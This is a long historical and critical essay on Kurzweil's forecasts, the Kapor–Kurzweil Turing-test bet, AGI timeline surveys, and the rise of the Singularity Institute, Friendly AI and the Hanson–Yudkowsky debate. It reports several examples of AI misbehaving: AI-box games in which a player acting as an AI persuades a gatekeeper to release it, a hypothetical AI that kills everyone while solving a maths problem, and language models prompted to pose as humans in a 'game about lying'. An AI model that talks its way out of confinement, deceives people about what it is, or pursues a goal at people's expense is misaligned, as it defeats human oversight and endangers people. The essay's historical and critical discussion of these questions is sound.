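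Of the predictions for 2019, the volunteers gave their best ratings to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue, followed by one about privacy. Kurzweil had written that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but that databases would still record practically everything they did, which was a good forecast to make in 1999. Armstrong asked the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world of 2019 rather than spring 2020, when the pandemic had suddenly moved most teaching and meetings online. Kurzweil had predicted that shift, but for different reasons.

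One of Armstrong's readers, who had graded the forecasts himself, thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but predicted software much better. For instance, no one makes ordinary chips from carbon nanotubes, but by 2019 people were using speech recognition, translation apps and large neural networks. If this reader is right, Kurzweil's predictions about AI deserve more trust than his overall score suggests, and those about nanobots deserve less.

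Some of his defenders say that he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. In 1999, Kurzweil made a set of forecasts for 2019 and predicted human-level AI by 2029. If he is always ten years early, most of the 2019 forecasts should come true by 2029, and human-level AI should arrive by 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, those dates become 2039 and 2059. But an average delay across phones, medicine and virtual reality may not apply to AI, where his forecasts seem to have been closest to on time.

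### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil made a public bet with Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the date of Kurzweil's most famous prediction. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor thought a machine might one day get top marks in an exam or win a quiz show, but that without a body and a human life it could not pass as human under close questioning.

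Turing had left open how long the test should last and who should judge it. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules that he and Kapor settled on:

- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each appoint one member, and those two choose the third.
- The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, making 24 hours of interviews in all.
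- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

The human judges and foils may not use machines to enhance their intelligence, whether through an implant or an external computer. A judge therefore can't ask another AI for help in spotting the machine.

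Under the ranking rule, a computer exactly as convincing as the foils could still fail. It would be equally likely to come first, second, third or last, and it must come at least second to pass. Because ties count in its favour, its chances would be somewhat better than even. But Kurzweil may call for tests before the final one in 2029 if he pays for them, and a single success wins the bet. With an even chance each time, a computer that took the test three times would have seven chances in eight of passing at least once.

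People have claimed several times that a machine has passed the Turing test. In June 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling a third of the judges. Kurzweil talked to it and was not impressed. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he refused to claim victory and expected a long period of dubious claims.

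The best claim so far that an AI system has passed the Turing test comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they recruited students and paid online participants and ran a randomized experiment whose design they had registered in advance. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. If the AI system imitated a person perfectly, interrogators would choose it about 50% of the time.

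Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. The researchers had told both models to adopt a persona, roughly that of a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without this instruction the models did much worse. Interrogators picked GPT-4o, an older model tested without the persona, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

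The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Jones called the test a "game about lying for the models" and said that models seemed very good at it (Rao, 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test*).

This is a real pass of a Turing test, since Turing wrote about five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator. The result doesn't settle the bet, because the committee has not run a test and the bet's rules are much stricter. Judges in the bet have two hours for each conversation, compared with five minutes divided between two conversations in the study. Two hours is long enough to teach the other party a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or ask it to reason through an unfamiliar problem. The committee can also choose judges who know how language models tend to fail. The study's interrogators spent much of their time on small talk,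 which a good persona is designed to handle.

The scoring also differs. A model in the study could win because the real person seemed dull or odd, whereas the computer in the bet has to do well against three people, and each judge may decide that all four candidates are human, or that none are.

By September 2025, 524 people had contributed to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus, and their combined forecast gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. GPT-4.5 is well behind the best current models, so a test today would be harder for the judges than the study suggests. Kapor might still win because of a procedural problem, such as a committee that can't agree on the judges.

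### How 2029 compares with other forecasts

Kurzweil treats passing a demanding Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, a 2026 article, reports that he still expects it by 2029 and now thinks that the date may be conservative. Other forecasters ask for different things:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
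|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, September 2025 | An AI that passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | April 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system that can pass a simpler Turing test, a school maths exam and a language puzzle, and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI": one system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, answer hard exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
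| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

(Each date is a median. Superforecasters are people with very good records in forecasting tournaments.)

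Much of the spread in these forecasts comes from differing definitions. An AI could pass for a person in a two-hour conversation and still be worse than a good lawyer at law or unable to assemble a model car. So Kurzweil could be right about the Turing test in 2029, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts could also be right about 2050.

The wording of the question also affects the answers more than it should. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When it asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined answer was 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled view.

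*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a median date later than 2050 without that assumption. However, the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

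When Kurzweil chose 2029, few AI researchers thought it was at all likely. It now falls between two of Metaculus's dates. He deserves credit for that, although he expected a different route. His other claim about 2029 looks much weaker. According to La Nación, he says medical progress now gives people back about four months of life expectancy for every year they live, and will give back a full year by 2029. Life expectancy in rich countries has recently risen by about two or three months a year at best, and nothing suggests it is about to rise four times as fast.

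### The complexity brake

A forecaster can get dates right with a bad theory, so the law of accelerating returns needs to be tested separately. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that it describes a trend that may not continue, and isn't a law in the physicist's sense.

Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving. But a singularity by 2045 would also need far better software, and they thought nobody could write it without first understanding in detail how human thinking works. They expected what they called the *complexity brake* to slow that work. As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it, so each further step gets harder. Allen and Greaves thought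 people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, which argued that software had improved enormously too. On one standard problem in production planning, computers had become 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. He also repeated his argument from the size of the genome, and concluded that researchers need to understand only a few basic patterns, which the brain repeats a huge number of times.

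The production-planning example is striking, but it shows only that mathematicians found much faster ways to solve a problem they already knew how to solve. Allen and Greaves were asking how anyone would get a machine to do things that nobody knew how to program.

Capable AI came from training models on huge amounts of text, an approach that neither side had emphasized and that required no detailed theory of human thought. Allen and Greaves may have been right that neuroscience slows down as it goes deeper, but progress in AI didn't depend on it. Kurzweil also wrongly expected AI to depend on neuroscience, but his dates have held up better than theirs. A complexity brake could still slow AI research, where good ideas may also get harder to find.

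### S-curves and milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a professional forecaster, has the more technical objection that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Populations, products and technologies follow S-curves, which look exponential only in their early part.

Exponential growth and an S-curve are very hard to tell apart at first. An exponential fitted to the early growth of an S-curve is only about 1% too high when the S-curve has reached 1% of its final level, and 11% too high at 10%. At the halfway point it is double the actual value, and the gap keeps widening after that. Someone with slightly noisy data might therefore not notice the difference until growth was about to slow.

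Modis thinks that Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, one for each paradigm, follows a larger S-curve of its own. This could be true, but we can't infer from it when the larger curve will bend. It is very hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve using only data from before its midpoint.

Modis also knows Kurzweil's milestones unusually well, because he assembled the collection that supplied many of the fifteen lists in Kurzweil's chart. In a 2002 paper, *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change*, Modis used thirteen sets of milestones to measure how complexity had grown since the beginning of the universe. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance was the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. So if the next milestone came in half the time, the earlier one must have added twice as much complexity.

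He then fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to the results. He preferred the S-curve, partly because it fitted better and partly because the exponential predicted world-changing events at an absurdly high rate. On the S-curve, the rate of change had already peaked and would fall from then on.

Kurzweil and Modis used much the same data, but Kurzweil concluded that change was about to explode and Modis concluded that it was about to slow down. This is good evidence that the milestones can't support either conclusion. Modis's method also turns the short gaps between recent events directly into large jumps in complexity. If the gaps are short only because historians remember more events from recent times, his peak is no more real than Kurzweil's singularity. His better, more general point is that a long run of exponential growth isn't evidence that the growth will continue.

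### Whether cheaper computing transforms the economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near* that even if computing keeps getting cheaper at Kurzweil's rate, the rest of life may not change as fast. He reissued the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thought it already contained the analysis that economists were looking for in their debates about AI and growth.

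Quiggin observed that people who work with computers had lived through very fast change, while progress in most other things had slowed greatly. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly. He also thought that nothing from recent biotechnology had affected people's lives as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill, though he wrote this before mRNA vaccines and the new weight-loss drugs, which weaken the claim. Believers in the singularity tended to reply that slow cars won't matter once people can send their minds at the speed of light, but this assumes that the singularity will happen.

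The economic part of his argument is that cheaper computing need not bring a proportionate change in the economy, because the effect depends on how much more of it people buy. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand. Suppose people spend 3% of their income on computing, and its price halves:

- With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and still spend 3%.
- With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and spend 6%.
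- With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 40% more and spend only 2.1%.

A sector's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its productivity growth. If computing has a 3% share and its productivity rises 40% a year, it adds about 1.2 percentage points to growth. But if the elasticity is 0.5, computing's share falls below 0.1% after ten halvings of its price, and the same 40% a year adds almost nothing. Moore's law could therefore continue while adding less to growth every year. If the elasticity is above 1, computing's share of the economy keeps rising and growth speeds up.

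William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, turned this into a set of tests for whether the economy is heading for runaway growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If it is, then on the demand side, people should be spending a rising share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. On the supply side, computers and other capital should be replacing workers so easily that a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital, and productivity should be rising ever faster.

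Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and demand for information goods didn't rise enough to make up for their falling prices. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were both growing, which was consistent with an approaching singularity. But they were growing slowly, and when Nordhaus extended the two trends, he found that a singularity would be most of a century away or more.

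These results count against Kurzweil's claim that exponential progress in computing is already speeding up change in the rest of the world. They are weaker evidence against a future singularity caused by AI, because Nordhaus measured how easily computers replaced workers when computers couldn't do most of what workers do. A company with a faster spreadsheet program still needs an accountant, but one with an AI that can do all of the accountant's work may not. Data from before such systems existed couldn't show how many companies would replace their accountants with AI.

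## The singularitarian movement and the founding of the Singularity Institute

Kurzweil expects the singularity to follow from trends that have run for a century, whether or not anyone campaigns for it. The first people to call themselves singularitarians in Yudkowsky's activist sense thought instead that a small group of programmers could bring it about within a decade or so, and that humanity might destroy itself if nobody did.

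### The Extropians and transhumanists

The movement came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The best-known transhumanists of the 1990s were the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Max More and a friend started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a busy email list followed. Its members, including Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky, argued about nanotechnology, digital money, copying minds into computers, and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

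Most Extropians distrusted governments. Yudkowsky traced the singularitarians' ancestry back through transhumanist anarcho-capitalism (the view that markets should replace the state) and libertarian science fiction to science and engineering. He first came across the word "singularity" in a book of Vinge's stories, and in 1996, aged 17, he put his first essay on the subject online. In 1999 he started a mailing list for singularitarians. A second list, SL4, followed in February 2000. The name was short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future someone can contemplate calmly.

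In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, Worley wrote that singularitarians, unlike other transhumanists, worked only on technologies that led directly to the singularity, because all other work would either become irrelevant afterwards or go much faster. On this view, someone who wanted to cure ageing should work on AI. Worley reported that all singularitarians expected the singularity by about 2030, and that the earliest predictions of a hard takeoff were for 2005 to 2010.

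### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky was 20 when he published the *Singularitarian Principles* on 1 January 2000. In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle an absolute test that would apply even to an AI, but most of them needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as parts of the definition of a singularitarian. The other five describe what singularitarians tend to believe, and a person can reject any of them and still be one.

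*Singularity*, the first of the four, covers what someone thinks will happen. Yudkowsky thought people should do much the same work now whichever version they expected, from economic growth fast enough to end poverty to a planet turned into tiny computers. *Activism* requires a singularitarian to do some of that work. He graded this too, giving 25% to someone who helps when the occasion arises, 50% to someone who looks for occasions, and 80% to someone who plans and creates them.

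*Ultratechnology* requires the singularity to be a natural event that people cause with technology. Yudkowsky counted pressing a button to do something as technology and chanting a spell to do it as magic. A new philosophy can't count as greater-than-human intelligence, however wise it makes people, because it involves no new hardware. A singularitarian could privately believe that the singularity would trigger Armageddon but had to keep the two terms distinct, and anyone who mainly wanted Armageddon should call himself an "Armageddonist".

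*Globalism* requires a singularity that happens to everyone. Yudkowsky argued that someone who hopes to be the first mind copied into a computer and leave everyone else behind isn't a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian. The principle doesn't require altruism. A singularitarian can be motivated by the wish to become a god, provided he thinks others can become gods too. He can even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, if he accepts that it will exterminate him as well. Yudkowsky made globalism part of the definition because he feared that people who wanted a private singularity would take over the word, and that critics would then be right to call singularitarians Nazis.

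The movement's hopes are clearer in the descriptive principles. *Apotheosis* is the possibility of endless growth in mind and character for every human being. *Intelligence* is a commitment to better thinking over any particular doctrine. Yudkowsky reasoned that nearly everyone in the past, including his younger self, had been wrong about the deepest questions, so he probably was too. He hoped this attitude would protect the movement from fanaticism.

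*Independence* means that each person pursues the singularity as a personal goal, with no leader. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write the code, none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to get what they all want. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had tried this yet. The last two principles, *Solidarity* and *Nonsuppression*, contain his case for hurrying.

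### The argument for haste

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity can't continue for ever with minds at the present human level. In the next thousand years, someone will build an AI or enhance a brain, whatever the safeguards.
2. Someone will also eventually build a weapon capable of killing everyone.
3. People can therefore choose only which comes first, a superweapon or a superintelligence.
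4. A superintelligence can have a conscience, whereas a weapon is blindly destructive.
5. So humanity's best chance is to create a superintelligence as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to be used as a weapon and lead to a very short war across the whole planet. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI, preferably 2005, and warned against counting on having until 2020.

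Delay would also lead directly to more deaths. About 150,000 people died every day, and a superintelligence might be able to stop that. All four of Yudkowsky's grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until it arrived.

He had several reasons for not trying to slow nanotechnology down instead. Like Kurzweil, he thought a ban would leave the research to more dangerous groups, such as rogue states or terrorists. He thought that for every transhumanist who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who felt the reverse, and if they sabotaged each other, less thoughtful people would end up in charge of both. He also expected fear to spread, so a law against one technology would soon become a law against all of them. He argued that nobody knew enough to choose safely between technologies, since AI hardware might need nanotechnology. He compared suppression to steering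 a car by shooting out its tyres. However, he supported stopping the spread of a dangerous technology once it existed, as with nuclear weapons.

The deadline was wrong, because as of 2026 nobody has the kind of nanotechnology he feared. The argument that bans drive work into worse hands depends on how easily the work can be hidden. Yudkowsky soon came to think that a small private team might write a self-improving AI, which would be very hard to police. Today's leading AI systems need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and a government could find those.

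The death toll also supports haste less than it seems to. About 150,000 people die each day, or 55 million a year, which was a little under 1% of the world's population in 2000. Suppose a badly made superintelligence would kill everyone and a good one would save everyone. If a year's delay raised the chance of success by about one percentage point, it would save more of the people now alive than it would lose. If each year also carried a 1% risk of a fatal war, the delay would have to raise the chance by two points.

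In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky saw nothing to gain from waiting, because he believed that any superintelligence would do what was right, no matter who built it or how quickly. He was even prepared to accept a "Shiva-Singularity", in which the superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, since dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age.

### An institute to build AI

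The 1999 plan was for volunteers and companies to develop an open-source AI together, much as they had built the web. The AI would first help programmers find errors and later become part of the programming language itself. Yudkowsky thought source code was the natural environment for a machine mind, while a human programmer was like a blind painter. That was a good guess, since programming is now one of the things AI does best.

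He also wanted a non-profit "Singularity Institute" to raise money and employ people. He expected a few large donors to provide most of the funds and hoped to find them among Silicon Valley's millionaires. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted the movement to oppose or evade the rules, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer-maintained history from Timelines. Brian Atkins provided the initial funding. By then Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would take fewer resources than he had supposed, so he dropped the open-source plan in favour of a private research team. In July 2001 the Institute launched Flare, a programming language intended to help build the AI. It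 cancelled Flare in 2003 and never built the AI.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped trusting intelligence

Yudkowsky later reconstructed his early case for superintelligence in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences. In 1997 he didn't know whether life had any meaning, but thought he could ignore the possibility that it had none. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and *D* the amount by which one action is better than another if it does. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good and the difference is zero. The expected difference is then *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*. As long as *p* is above zero, the action that would be better if life had meaning has the higher expected value.

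The meaning of life seemed to Eliezer Yudkowsky too hard for humans to work out, so he concluded that people should build a superintelligence to do it. He answered the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity by arguing that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case building it could not be wrong.

The argument works only if any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. But a machine could know exactly what people mean by "right" and have no reason to care. Yudkowsky came to believe that his central mistake was to have equated what human beings call right with an argument that would compel every possible mind.

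Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with a small objection, which he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He realized that some people would not want an AI to kill them even if life had no meaning. The easy answer was that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect their wishes either. But these people would then have a motive to back a rival project that did respect their wishes, and Yudkowsky had thought that nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over the singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work and would presumably prefer to live.

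He decided to give the AI a fallback morality for this one case. To do that, he had to work out, for the first time, how to put a morality into a machine in terms a programmer could use. The more he worked on it, the less he trusted his belief that a superintelligence would find the right morality by itself.

Yudkowsky gives this account from memory and warns that he doesn't fully trust it. But the *Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, show him halfway through the change. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether a superintelligence's ethics would include anything humans would recognize as kindness.

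### Friendly AI

Two months later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the new aim. A Friendly AI is one that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. It has to remain Friendly however intelligent it becomes, so its designers can't rely on it being ignorant or mistaken. They should also assume they can't confine it by force.

Yudkowsky tried to show that confining an AI is difficult with a game in which he played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. The volunteers' history records three of these games between 2002 and 2005, all of which he won. He lost two later games. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers or how often the same approach would work.

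Nobody could list the right action for every situation, so the AI would need to understand the purposes behind people's rules. Yudkowsky imagined a planet whose political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI in charge of the traffic would find out which side is safer and direct cars to drive on it. Ideally, it would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well meant.

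He also discussed a now-standard example of AI going wrong. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out that everybody who hears this story knows at once that the AI has behaved badly. An AI that fully understood what these people already know might need no crude restrictions. But this has the same problem as his 1997 argument, because an AI could understand that people would object and still carry on. Much of the almost 300-page book is about designing an AI that would care about such objections.

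The new aim didn't immediately slow the movement. Yudkowsky's policy chapter still put a minus sign beside regulation and giving up the technology. Worley considered the chance of disaster high at the time but expected it to fall significantly within a few years, and he wanted the singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". The FAQ said that readers frightened by the idea should help make the technology safe rather than block it.

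In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described finally realizing that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to build an AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for a solution probably wouldn't be first, and its work would probably make no difference.

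Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness wasn't a part that someone could add to a finished AI, because the purpose of the whole design was to do the right thing. He told Legg to ignore his rivals and the time pressure. Legg's point about being first was a version of Yudkowsky's own 1999 argument that there was no time to lose. In his reply, Yudkowsky explained why a group that cares about safety shouldn't build an unsafe AI, but he didn't address what would happen if a less careful group built one first.

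The Institute's stated purpose in its tax filings, which Timelines collects, changed along with his views:

| Years | Stated purpose, in short |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop a safe, self-modifying AGI and encourage a community of researchers |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
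| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research and advice, and build one only "as necessary" |

### The Summits, Kurzweil and the change of name

The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the kind of donor Yudkowsky had hoped for, offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000. In May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, and by 2012 it had held six more, in California and New York.

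Kurzweil helped to launch the Summit and was its most famous speaker. He also sat on the Institute's board for about three years from 2007. The arrangement suited both sides, since the Institute's event gained his audience and he gained a place to speak. But he expected people to merge with machines at a pace set by progress in hardware, while Yudkowsky thought everything depended on the goals of the first self-improving AI. Outsiders missed this difference because the two men shared a stage. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, wrongly assuming he was a follower of Kurzweil, and recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview didn't go well.

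The Summits also brought AI researchers together with investors. Legg and Demis Hassabis met Thiel through the 2010 event, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors. The Institute thus helped one of the leading AI companies get started at a time when it was telling people not to rush AI development.

In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It taught short courses about fast-improving technologies and accelerating change in general, mostly to executives and entrepreneurs.

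The Institute lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he wouldn't recommend the Institute. He questioned both its competence and its arguments. Among other things, he asked why people couldn't build "tool AI", which would work out answers and leave humans to act on them. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's director the year before, read a draft and said that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the organization's past competence, or ones that it had never answered clearly in writing.

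Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse it with the University. Announcing the new name, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan". The Institute had already passed its rationality training to a separate organization and would now do only research. Another post on its blog described this as a move away from "movement-building".

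Few people seem to have missed the old name. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* thought that "singularity" had largely lost its meaning and gave newcomers odd first impressions. Yudkowsky called the term obsolete on his website. Singularity University didn't continue the Summit in its original form.

### "The rapture for nerds"

In the same 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as Vinge's article, Horgan wrote that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's name for it, "the rapture for nerds", which refers to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. Horgan understood the longing behind this vision, but thought scientists and engineers should work on real problems such as poverty, war and disease.

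The singularitarians' own writings contain plenty of support for the comparison. They looked forward to an event that would end suffering and death and turn people into something like gods, and Yudkowsky named one of his principles "Apotheosis". Worley wrote of a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would keep everyone safe afterwards. Yudkowsky also said he no longer felt guilty about any of the world's evils because he was working to end them all, a benefit that many believers would recognize.

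This is a reason for suspicion even if nobody mentions the supernatural. People who badly want to escape death are likely to accept weak arguments that they can, and to expect the escape within their own lifetimes. The early dates the movement predicted for the singularity fit that pattern, as does the way some members prepared for disappointment. According to the FAQ, most singularitarians agreed that if there had been no singularity by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it, which meant they would never have to conclude that the idea was wrong.

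Yudkowsky had foreseen the charge and answered it with the principle of Ultratechnology. He told singularitarians to treat anyone who brought mysticism into the subject as a poser. The principle does separate the singularity from religion in one important respect. Engineers can examine the claim, because the event has ordinary causes and will happen only if people build something that works. But the principle governs how singularitarians talk and what methods they use. It can't show that their motives aren't religious, because Yudkowsky allowed religious motives as long as people mostly kept quiet about them.

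The better reply is that a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In 1935, a warning that a single bomb would burn a whole city would have sounded like something from the Book of Revelation. Horgan's comparison is a good reason to discount singularitarians' confidence, but it doesn't identify a false step in Good's argument or anyone else's, and a critic still has to find one. The same is true of Yudkowsky's later, gloomier forecasts. They are hard to explain as wishful thinking, but religions also threaten people with damnation, so pessimism doesn't prove that a forecast is scientific.

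A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay made a more precise comparison, with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth being a Christian. If an unfriendly AI could destroy everything, the commenter argued, then even a tiny probability of one would justify any amount of work on Friendly AI. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, replied that Pascal's wager fails because Christianity is no more probable than an opposite religion in which only unbelievers are saved, and that Friendly AI has no such counterpart. This is a fair reply if the danger is reasonably likely. If it were extremely unlikely, people who wanted to prevent human extinction would do better to spend their money on a threat like asteroids, where both the risk and the remedy are known.

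### The TESCREAL critique

A newer, more political criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who in 2023 coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern movement that hopes to spread intelligence through the universe. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres's paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

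Gebru and Torres argue that these are overlapping parts of one bundle of ideologies descended from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a president of the British Eugenics Society. In Gebru and Torres's view, people who hold these ideologies use the threat of extinction and the promise of utopia to justify building AGI. They regard AGI as "inherently unsafe" because engineers can properly test a machine with one defined job, but not a system that is supposed to do anything. They also say that the focus on AGI draws money and attention away from harm that AI is already doing, for example when biased algorithms disadvantage minorities.

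The early history of the Singularity Institute supports much of this. Yudkowsky himself said that singularitarianism came from transhumanism and Extropianism, and the Institute recruited on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum. Yudkowsky's argument for haste is also a clear example of what Gebru and Torres describe, because he used the danger of extinction to justify building a superintelligence as fast as possible and resisting regulation.

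The claim about eugenics is weaker. Eugenicists tried to control who could have children, whereas the *Principles* promise the same growth to every human being and exclude anyone who wants it only for a few. Both movements did value intelligence very highly, and Yudkowsky wrote of its "sovereignty". But a shared intellectual ancestor doesn't prove that people today hold that ancestor's views, and neither does a resemblance to religion prove that they are wrong.

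Critics of the acronym TESCREAL also object to the grouping. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, accused Gebru and Torres of treating very different philosophies as a single movement and taking thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines contradictory beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist and that he was apparently great friends with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical" and said it left out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

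The grouping is least helpful on whether anyone should build AGI, because it puts people who want to build it quickly together with people who want to stop it. The second camp includes the Institute, which eventually called for a halt after it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gebru and Torres reply that both camps believe AGI will bring either paradise or extinction, and that both distract from present-day problems. But a government deciding whether to permit the next large AI system would get opposite advice from the two camps.

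## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky emphasized the goals of the first self-improving AI because he expected it to become more powerful than anyone who might correct it. Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Vinge in 1998 about the pace of progress, thought this very unlikely. They argued about it in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared at the time, and again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts and a transcript of the live debate.

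Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

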